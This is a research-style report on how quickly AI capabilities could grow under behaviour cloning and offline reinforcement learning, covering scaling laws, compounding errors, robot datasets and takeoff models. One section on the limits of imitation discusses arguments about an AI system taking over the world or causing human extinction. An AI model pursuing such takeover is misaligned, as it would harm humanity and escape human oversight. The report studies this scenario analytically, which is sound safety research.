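# How fast AI capabilities can grow under behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning

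## What are behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, and what counts as fast?

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning use only records to train a computer system to act. In behaviour cloning, the records show what somebody did, and the system learns to do the same. In offline reinforcement learning, the records also include scores for how well things went, and the system is trained towards the behaviour that would score best. Neither method lets the system try anything out while it learns, unlike online reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, collects a score and adjusts, often millions of times.

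The difference is relevant to the old question of how quickly AI systems could go from matching people to far surpassing them. Large language models get most of their training by predicting text that people wrote, although developers now usually add some online reinforcement learning at the end. If the systems get most of their abilities from copying, progress might slow down near the level of the people who supplied the examples. But it might not slow down if a system copied AI researchers well enough to speed up AI research.

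### A robot that pours water

A robot arm has to fill a glass from a jug. Ten times a second it receives a camera image and must pick a movement, such as tilting the jug a little further, holding it still or tilting it back. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns everything observed so far into a choice of movement. It is usually a neural network, which gives each possible movement a probability. The *demonstrator* is a person who guides the arm by hand through a few hundred pours while a computer records the images and movements. If every gram of water in the glass earns a point and every gram on the table loses one, the total for one pour is the *return*.

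Behaviour cloning ignores the points. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, give the quantity that it makes as small as possible, its loss, as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $h_i$ is the history up to step $i$, $a_i$ is the demonstrator's next movement, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, a network with adjustable numbers $\theta$. If the network gave that movement a probability of 0.9, the loss at that step is about 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss stops falling.

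The formula contains no reward. If the demonstrator spills one pour in five, a perfect clone also spills one in five, because the spills count as behaviour to copy. That is why a textbook definition such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that cloning assumes an expert made the data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead lets the demonstrator be any policy, good or bad, and the aim is to come close to its return on a reward function that the learner never sees. A low loss is only a means to that end. As Tuyls and colleagues note, people want an imitator to earn a high return, which they have to measure separately by letting the trained policy act.

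Small errors can also compound. The robot tilts slightly too far, faces a water level that no recording contains, and errs again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, a clone's worst-case number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. It grows only as $H\epsilon$ if the demonstrator can also label the right action in the situations the learner reaches. For a pour of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the worst case is roughly one mistake per pour without those extra labels and one per hundred pours with them. Foster and colleagues have since shown that, with the logarithmic loss above, much of this gap disappears when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and one network handles every step.

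Offline reinforcement learning starts from a richer record. Each entry holds a situation, a movement, the situation that followed and the reward. The goal is the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually at or just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Online reinforcement learning has the same goal. The offline version must reach it from the fixed dataset, and nobody runs the policy until training is over.

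Offline reinforcement learning can make use of bad pours, because training can favour the movements that left the table dry. It can also join the good opening of one pour to the good ending of another. Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot with experience of onion-and-meat soup and of carrot-and-cucumber soup could probably learn to make onion-and-carrot soup without cooking anything new. But doing better than the recorded behaviour means acting differently from it, so training must estimate what those different actions would lead to. If nobody ever tipped the jug quickly, the data can't show whether quick tipping fills the glass sooner or floods the table. An online learner would tip the jug and find out. An offline learner can't, so its success depends on *coverage*, meaning whether the dataset includes the situations and actions that a better policy would need. Levine and colleagues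 write that where these are missing, finding the high-reward behaviour may be impossible.

Offline reinforcement learning can also be called "batch" or "off-policy" reinforcement learning, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, but many off-policy methods keep collecting new data while they train.

### Predicting text as behaviour cloning

A language model is a policy too. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is the history and the next token is the action, so the probability $P$ of a whole passage $y$, made of $T$ tokens, after a prompt $x$ is a product of single choices:

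$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of training methods on this reading. The negative logarithm of the product has the same form as the robot's loss, since it sums the negative log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens the writer chose. The writers are the demonstrators, and each token they write is a recorded action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) accordingly treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

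Text differs from pouring in that its demonstrators are a vast crowd of writers of every level of skill, rather than one person with a steady hand. Good prediction therefore depends on working out from the passage what sort of writer produced it. A physics textbook and a page of confident nonsense, for example, are likely to continue differently. Text also mostly leaves out the trial, error and calculation behind what the writers put down.

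A model trained to copy people's writing can predict it better than people can. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared humans and models on ordinary web text. One test measured how often the top guess was right, and another measured perplexity, which depends on how much probability the guesser gives to the true token. Humans did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, relatively small models that are too weak to be used for writing reports. Predicting the next token in text by many different people is a different skill from doing the things they write about, so matching humans on the training loss is weak evidence that a model can match them at a job.

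### The stages of a current language model

Developers train a current model in stages, which lie along a spectrum according to who produced the training text and whether anything scores it.

| Stage | Source of the text | What training pushes towards | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mostly human writing | The writer's next token | Behaviour cloning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model answers to instructions, by people or machines | The next token of the given answer | Behaviour cloning |
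| Distillation | Outputs of another, usually stronger, model | That model's outputs | Behaviour cloning with a machine as demonstrator |
| Preference training on fixed data | Recorded pairs of answers | The preferred answer over the rejected one | Close kin of offline reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts | The model's own new answers | A higher score from a checker | Online reinforcement learning |

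You can't always tell from a training stage's name which row it belongs in. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in making a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so in this case an outsider can check. Pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens produced a base model, which continues the user's text rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). The next stage, "midtraining", used a further 100 billion tokens, which already included instructions and written-out reasoning that one would expect only in fine-tuning.

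Supervised fine-tuning then turned the base model into one that reasons at length before it answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, for the smaller version, this stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning was therefore distillation. Olmo 3 only copied at this stage, but some of the traces it copied came from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with online reinforcement learning. Anyone who cites such a model as proof of what imitation can do should take that earlier reinforcement learning into account.

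Preference training is also hard to classify. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning, whereas in the older method a reinforcement learning algorithm has the model write new answers and a second network scores them. *What Broke & Why* describes the pairs as the model's own answers, judged by humans, but in Olmo 3 other models often wrote them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In either case, the pairs stay fixed during training, which makes DPO similar to offline reinforcement learning, with comparisons in place of rewards.

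The last stage of training is the only one in which Olmo 3 learns from what it has just done. The model attempts a task, a *verifier* such as a test program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to this stage. For the larger reasoning model, they report about 56 days of training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs: about 47 for pre-training and its extensions, and 9 for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together. Text prediction therefore took more than four-fifths of the training time. A later version had a longer run of reinforcement learning, and the largest commercial developers may divide their time quite differently.

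The order of stages is not fixed either. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose post-training began with distillation, then used DPO, and then alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Self-training, in which a model imitates its own best outputs, falls between the rows of the table. The source of the text matters because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, outside text can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, while its own attempts reveal the mistakes it actually makes.

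### Takeoff, and Bostrom's ratio

A *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Writers disagree about what counts as fast. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* instead counts months or years as slow. A threshold of months or less suits this report's question better than either, because it can be compared with the length of a training run. In six months, a developer could repeat a run as long as Olmo 3's about three times. A fast takeoff could still be smooth, following a curve that forecasters had predicted.

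Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Bostrom describes the pace with a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) models the effort as $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\alpha I$ comes from the system itself and $\beta$ from human researchers. If $R$ is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy discoveries come first, the growth rate levels off and intelligence grows almost linearly.

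Exponential growth can be slow. Once the system's own effort dominates, the doubling time is about $0.69\,k/\alpha$. If $k/\alpha$ is ten years, intelligence doubles every seven years, which is too slow to call an explosion. If $k/\alpha$ is one month, intelligence doubles every three weeks. The speed depends on this ratio, but we can't calculate the speed from Bostrom's account because, as Benthall complains, he gives no units for these quantities.

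Benthall then argues that recalcitrance must be high for prediction, which is what imitators learn. An ideal predictor can improve its accuracy of calculation, its speed, its prior assumptions or its data. He finds a hard limit for the first two and holds that a system cannot intelligently revise its own prior assumptions. The remaining option is to get more data, which requires interacting with the outside world. The point about data applies well to a system that learns from a fixed record, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Real networks are far from ideal predictors, so better algorithms may improve them a great deal before they reach any limit, and researchers change a network's built-in assumptions whenever they redesign it.

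Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low because a human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not already have read most of it on the way to human level. Pre-training on trillions of tokens has largely supported the commenter's point, since language models have already used that source of easy improvement to reach their current level.

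### Three rates of improvement

"How fast can it improve?" has three readings, and arguments about imitation often slide from one to another.

One way capabilities can grow is within a single training run, as one network works through its data. The training method matters most directly here. A behaviour-cloned model's loss cannot fall below a floor set by how unpredictable its demonstrators are, and scaling laws describe how quickly it approaches that floor. An offline learner can outperform its demonstrators, but only as far as its dataset covers the situations and actions that better behaviour requires. An online learner produces new data as it improves, so its supply does not run out in the same way, but it needs a score worth improving, and every attempt takes time and compute.

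The gain from one model generation to the next also reflects additional chips, cleaner data, better network designs and the engineers' work. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 2 at 32 billion parameters scored 0.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and that Olmo 3.1 at the same size scored 78.1%. Olmo 3.1 had new pre-training data, distilled reasoning and more reinforcement learning, and we can't separate the effects of these changes using the two scores alone. Even a developer who used only imitation could make each generation better than the last by finding better demonstrators, including earlier models.

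AI capabilities can also grow through AI systems doing AI research. In Benthall's version of the ratio, human effort is $\beta$ and this contribution is $\alpha I$. Its size depends on how good the research is, regardless of whether the system doing it learned by copying or by trial and error. The training method still matters indirectly, because imitation might not produce a capable researcher, or might produce one that can't absorb results no human had written down when its training ended. A cap on what one imitator gains in one training run would therefore not by itself cap how fast AI systems could improve AI through research. Imitation-trained systems that did good research could, for example, design online reinforcement learning for their successors.

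## How fast does an imitator improve with more data and compute?

An imitator's training loss falls along a smooth curve as its developer adds data and compute, and each extra unit lowers the loss by less than the one before. The imitator's performance usually improves as the loss falls, up to about the level of its demonstrators, although in long tasks such as driving a lower loss may not improve performance. How long this improvement can continue depends on the supply of demonstrations, which is large for text and small for robots.

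### A power law with a floor

To find a *scaling law*, researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula to the results. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI made this popular for language models, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind refined it. Studies of imitation in games and robotics have since borrowed their methods. The usual formula is a power law plus a constant:

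$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

$C$ is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and $L$ is the lowest loss a developer can reach with it. $E$ is the part of the loss that compute can't lower, because the demonstrators themselves are unpredictable. If a person in a given situation tilts the jug further half the time and holds it still the other half, even a perfect clone has a loss of 0.69 at that step. The other term, $aC^{-b}$, is the reducible loss.

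If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, so halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.05 for language models, but they didn't fit a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues did, and their results imply an exponent closer to 0.15. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times removes about half.

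With either exponent, the law alone does not produce acceleration. To cut the reducible loss by the same percentage every year, a developer has to multiply compute by the same factor every year. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute annually cuts the reducible loss by about 3% a year. That percentage would rise from year to year only if compute grew faster than exponentially or researchers found better methods that change $a$ and $b$.

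It is hard to say how much an 11% cut in loss improves ability, because the loss is an average over every token or movement, and most of them are easy to predict. A small fall in the average could come from slightly better guesses at common words, or from getting the one difficult step in a proof right. So the link between loss and ability has to be measured in each field.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with a hundred times the compute, both should grow tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured putting more of the extra compute into model size. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of this disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

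### Clones of game-playing programs

Tuyls and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of imitation, because their demonstrators were programs that could produce as much data as the researchers wanted. For each of eight Atari games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, they trained an expert network with online reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion steps of its play. They also used NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time and can last for thousands of steps. The demonstrator for NetHack was AutoAscend, which follows hand-written rules, and the team extended an existing dataset of 3 billion steps to about 55 billion.

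The clones had between 1,000 and 5 million parameters for Atari, and between 200,000 and 200 million for NetHack. Compute budgets ranged from $10^{14}$ to $5\times10^{18}$ operations. For each budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve. A network that is too small can't represent the expert's behaviour, while one too large uses up the budget before it has learned from enough steps. The lowest loss on each curve fell as a power law in compute, with a constant added where the loss visibly approached a floor. In NetHack, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.61 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.39.

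The team then let every clone play, for 100 games each in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack. Average return $R$ fitted a related formula, which with a positive exponent $c$ is

$$R(C) = \frac{1}{a\,C^{-c} + b}$$

As compute grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the return levels off at $1/b$. A formula of the same form related return to loss, so return rose smoothly as loss fell.

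In seven of the Atari games, the clones reached the expert's average score, and the fitted curves level off there. The Space Invaders clones had too little training compute to get that far. One would expect this limit, since a clone copies the expert's bad games along with its good ones. The limit can be above human level. The Breakout expert was superhuman, so its clone could be too. To exceed the demonstrators' average, a clone needs something more, such as many demonstrators whose mistakes cancel out.

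In NetHack, the team used the fitted laws to pick model sizes for three larger runs, on 40 and 55 billion steps. The loss came out almost exactly as predicted, and the scores were slightly better than predicted. These are the scores for the character that the team used to compare agents, a human monk:

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN-Offline | Offline reinforcement learning | 0 |
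| CQL | Offline reinforcement learning | 56 |
| IQL | Offline reinforcement learning | 201 |
| CDGPT5 clone | Behaviour cloning | 1,058 |
| Earlier transformer clone | Behaviour cloning | 1,974 |
| diff History LM | Behaviour cloning from a pre-trained network | 4,504 |
| Scaled clone | Behaviour cloning | 7,784 |
| Best agent with online fine-tuning | Behaviour cloning, then online reinforcement learning | 10,588 |
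| AutoAscend, average in the dataset | Hand-written rules | 17,274 |

The scaled clone earned 45% of the score of its demonstrator, AutoAscend. It scored almost 40 times as high as the best offline reinforcement learning baseline, but much of that gap comes from scale. The three baselines came from an earlier project, whose own smaller-scale clone, CDGPT5, scored 1,058, about five times as high as the best of them. Online fine-tuning raised another agent's score to 10,588, still well short of AutoAscend's. Human players average about 127,000, so all the agents in the table play weakly. The scaled clone's score comes from a single training run.

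More compute alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the fitted curve flattens well below AutoAscend's score. One likely reason is that the clone had less information than the program it copied, since AutoAscend keeps track of what has happened throughout the game. When Tuyls and colleagues gave the clone a longer history, its loss kept falling noticeably up to about 4,096 steps, and it fell further when they added the player's inventory, which earlier clones had lacked. An imitator can therefore stop improving before it matches its demonstrator if the demonstrator acts on information missing from the training data. Something similar may be true of a language model trained on published proofs without the mathematician's scratch work.

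Tuyls and colleagues also ran smaller tests of online reinforcement learning from scratch, which is not limited to AutoAscend's level. They extrapolated the results to estimate what it would take to reach the average human score. One fit gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps of play, and another gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. The forecast is very rough, since the two estimates of play differ by a factor of fourteen, but both are far more than the 55 billion steps that the largest clones used.

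### Human players and drivers

People demonstrate less regularly than programs, but Pearce and colleagues again found power laws in the loss when they studied 8.6 years of recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a fast team-combat game. The exponents depended on how the network processed the screen. When it split each image into 540 tokens, extra compute was best used mostly for more data, with the optimal amount growing as compute to the power 0.68. When it compressed each image into a single summary, the fit favoured larger models, and the optimal amount of data grew only as compute to the power 0.34.

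This is partly because only 16 of every 556 tokens in the 540-token version are actions, so the network gets a training signal from about 3% of the tokens it processes. A developer can't reuse the exponents for language models and has to run a new set of small experiments for each kind of imitator.

Pearce and colleagues measured the clones' loss but not how well they played. To justify this, they re-analysed Tuyls's results and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 between loss and return in every environment they checked. This is good evidence that loss tracks return when the demonstrators are skilled programs and no recorded step is used twice, as in those experiments, but weaker evidence for human data, which mixes good and bad players.

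In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced people across many 3D games, then tested the networks in play. Loss on held-out recordings fell as a power law in the amount of data. Scores in two simple test games did not rise steadily with network size. In a shooting game, the four networks scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 from smallest to largest, and in a hovercraft race the 300-million-parameter network tied with the largest. Each figure averages only three runs, so chance may explain some of the unevenness.

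More data and bigger networks also helped with a weakness of cloning called *causal confusion*. A clone of a human driver may learn to brake whenever the brake light on the dashboard is on, because the two go together in every recording. It then predicts the driver's braking well in recordings but fails when it has to decide for itself when to brake. Yue and colleagues found that larger networks with more data relied more on real causes, such as what was on the screen, and less on such coincidences. Even so, their early models did well on recordings and badly in live games. They traced this to small differences between the compressed training video and the uncompressed live picture, and largely fixed the problem by randomly distorting the training images.

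*NitroGen* (2026) covers the most games of these studies, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It could cover so many because it reconstructed the players' button presses from existing video, which is far cheaper than hiring players.

Loss and performance diverge more sharply in driving. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of real driving, for *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In *open-loop* tests, the model predicts the next six seconds of a recorded drive, and its error is the distance between its path and the human driver's. This error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so ten times the data cut it by about 35%.

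In *closed-loop* tests, where the model drives in a simulator and has to deal with the results of its own choices, no power law appeared. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily. Safety and comfort improved quickly until somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, then more slowly, and obedience to traffic rules rose unevenly. Zheng and colleagues warn that the two test settings don't fully match, so the tests may account for some of the difference. Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that closed-loop results improved with scale. The slowdown may therefore be specific to one model, dataset or simulator.

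Adding examples of situations the model handled badly helped more than adding data indiscriminately. Zheng and colleagues doubled the share of two such kinds of road situation in the training set while keeping its total size the same. Open-loop results in those situations improved by 10% to 17%, and by 23% to 33% when they quadrupled the share.

### Why errors compound

An open-loop test puts the model back on the human's path at every step, so it can't reveal errors that build up. The worst-case bound on such errors, which grows with the square of the task's length, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010). To see where the square comes from, suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that the clone departs from its demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it is still on the demonstrator's path, and that each bad step costs one point. In the worst case, the clone never recovers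 from its first departure. A departure at step $t$ then ruins that step and all the later ones, so the expected cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon\,T^2$$

Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the imitator's total error, because the imitator has twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake can affect twice as many later steps on average.

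A clone with an error rate of 1% per step has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. To have a 37% chance at 1,000 steps, it would need an error rate of 0.1%. If error rates fell with data as slowly as the open-loop driving error did, that tenfold cut would take about 200,000 times the data. This is only an illustration, because the driving error measures distance from a human's path rather than an error rate, but it shows how slow progress on long tasks could be if nothing else changed.

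An attempt can often succeed despite some errors. Drivers drift within their lane and steer back, and writers correct their own mistakes. A clone trained on demonstrations that include recoveries can learn to recover too, so that one error doesn't ruin the rest of the attempt.

Foster and colleagues avoid the square by changing the question. Ross and Bagnell's analysis takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how well a clone can match whole attempts. The logarithmic loss suits this, because the log probabilities of the single steps add up to the log probability of the entire attempt. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound has roughly this form:

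$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The left side is the return the clone $\hat\pi$ loses compared with its demonstrator. $R_{\max}$ is the most an attempt can earn, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the learner is choosing between. The length of the task, $T$, doesn't appear directly. If every step can earn a point, $R_{\max}$ equals $T$, and the right side grows in proportion to length instead of its square. If the only reward is one point for finishing the job, the right side doesn't depend on length.

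The result assumes that one network chooses the action at every step. If each step has its own rule instead, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the clone's shortfall again grows with the square of $T$. If the demonstrator doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The network must also be able to reproduce the demonstrator, which a NetHack clone without AutoAscend's memory can't do. Language models use one network for every step, but the human writers they imitate are inconsistent.

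A practical remedy is to record what a person would do after the clone has gone wrong. Yue and colleagues had a person watch a trained policy play, take over whenever it got stuck and hand control back afterwards. They trained only on the person's actions. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data. This is still imitation because it uses no reward, but it requires running the policy, so it goes beyond learning from a fixed record.

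### Robots need variety

For robots, the number of places and objects in the recordings can matter more than the number of recordings. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports on more than 40,000 demonstrations, recorded with handheld grippers, and more than 15,000 test runs on real robots. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers tested each policy in rooms and with objects missing from its training data. The policies' shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training rooms and objects.

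More demonstrations in the same rooms helped only at first. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 combinations of room and object, and at about 1,600 with 32. The researchers therefore recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of many different places. Four people spent one afternoon collecting demonstrations this way for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms.

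The afternoon's work relied on a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a huge number of images. When the team trained the same network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. On the mouse task, 32 combinations gave a score of about 0.93, but the researchers predict that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. They also found that error on held-out recordings often did not track performance on the real robot, which is a reason for caution about robot studies that report only loss.

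Robot datasets have since grown much larger. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, although its scaling tests used only about 20,000. For these tests, the developers pre-trained a 5-billion-parameter network on increasing shares of the 20,000 hours, gave each version the same further training on robot data, and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Success was 26% without the gripper recordings, 53% with an eighth of the 20,000 hours and 75% with all of them. The last doubling of the data added six percentage points. Success also rose with model size, from 61% at roughly 2 billion parameters to 75% at 5 billion and 79% at 10 billion.

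Several other projects found similarly steady but slowing gains. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success kept rising as recordings from real robots grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) used first-person video of human activity, and the error in predicting robot movements fell by a fixed amount each time the hours of video grew by the same factor, from 100 up to 5,000 hours.

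*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extended such video to 50,000 hours. With one network design, success in familiar settings rose from 71.2% at 100 hours to 80.0% at 10,000, or about 4.4 points for every tenfold increase. With a stronger design, it stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% over the whole range, while success in unfamiliar settings kept rising. So extra data may mainly help robots do in new settings what they already do well in familiar ones.

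The largest figures come from a company's own reports. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) claims 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings and a power law relating the amount of data to error on later tasks. According to the company, networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If so, some plateaus in smaller studies may be due to network size, and a developer could get past them with a larger network.

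### How many demonstrations are there?

Human text is by far the largest stock of demonstrations. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates the usable public supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for low-quality text and for using the same text more than once. The paper projected that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

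That is about 50 times what Olmo 3 used in pre-training, but only ten times what a developer training on 30 trillion tokens already uses. Under Hoffmann's rule, ten times the data calls for a hundred times the compute. This increase would remove about a fifth of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.05, and about half if it is 0.15. If training compute grew fourfold every year, the developer would reach that scale in a little over three years. After that, further gains from copying public human text would have to come from larger networks, better methods or more careful data selection.

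Training repeatedly on the same data helps only up to a point. Pearce and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that language models can go through the same data up to four times and do almost as well as they would with fresh data. With many more passes, the benefit of extra compute fades. Robot models have the same problem. In the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tests, networks trained on an eighth or a quarter of the 20,000 hours began to overfit, so their error on held-out recordings fell and then rose. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that a scaling law designed for limited data closely predicted a robot model's loss, which lets developers estimate when more recordings would be worth the money.

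The most useful kinds of text are also only a small part of the total. Advanced AI research, for example, makes up a tiny part of the internet. The driving results suggest that a small amount of well-chosen data can partly make up for this shortage, but few people can produce such data, and their work is expensive.

Robots have no source of training data equivalent to the internet. Demonstrations are usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The Xiaomi developers describe this method as slow, costly and dependent on hardware. Handheld grippers and wearable devices make collection cheaper because people can record demonstrations without a robot. Assuming wages of $20 per recorded hour, Generalist AI's 270,000 hours would have cost about $5.4 million in labour, and ten times as many would cost about $54 million. Equipment, checking and travel to thousands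 of different places would add to that. A large technology company could afford it, so time may be a tighter limit than money.

Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week to its dataset of 270,000 hours of recordings. At that rate, growing the dataset tenfold would take almost five years. The company also reported that its computers can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to go through the whole dataset in under five days. Collection has sped up since then, and the company later claimed more than half a million hours, according to the news article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Still, people make each recording at human speed, and each further step of improvement needs several times more recordings.

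Programs produce demonstrations much faster than people do. Tuyls and colleagues could add about 52 billion steps of NetHack because AutoAscend, the program they copied, takes little compute to run, and they note that data would have been the bottleneck with a slow simulator or a human expert. A developer who copies a program can have almost unlimited demonstrations, but the program's own skill then limits how well plain cloning can perform.

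## Can an imitator outperform those it imitates?

The Atari clones levelled off at their experts' average score, and there is a simple argument that every imitator must stop somewhere similar. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from its demonstrators. If it played much better chess than they do, it would be easy to tell apart from them, and so would be a bad imitator.

Imitators sometimes outperform everyone they learned from. They can average out individual people's mistakes, combine what different people know, and work faster than a person. Some of these gains are large, but most happen only once.

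### The case for a limit

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let everyone die. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, so training a capable learner to imitate people steers it away from such behaviour.

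David Krueger argued in 2019 that imitators might drift towards optimal behaviour, because learners tend to favour simple rules that fit their data, and "do this as well as possible" can be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data at once. A rule under which people act like people in most situations but perfectly in a few is more complicated than one under which they always act like people. Even very thorough human effort, such as engineers spending years making chips smaller, looks nothing like the extreme optimisation that Krueger's argument needs, such as taking over the world first to be sure of succeeding.

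The reply is convincing about extreme optimisation but weaker for small, closed problems. Good players of noughts and crosses play optimally, so an imitator might well learn the perfect rule from them.

The paper is about extinction, and its premise allows capabilities to grow quickly. A system could match the best living person in every field and run as a million fast copies while still choosing each action as some human would. But the premise counts against one kind of fast takeoff, in which an imitator passes human level and keeps improving just because its developer trains it for longer. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, whose training aims to make them "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

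Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn the limit into a short proof. Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators, $f_1$ to $f_k$, each equally likely to act in any situation. A perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour, $\bar f$, so its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An imitator can't outperform the best demonstrator if all the demonstrators act equally often in every situation and the imitator chooses each action exactly as often as they did. Its performance is then an average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best of them. If either assumption fails, the imitator can exceed this limit.

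### Cancelling out mistakes

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4 = 0.648$$

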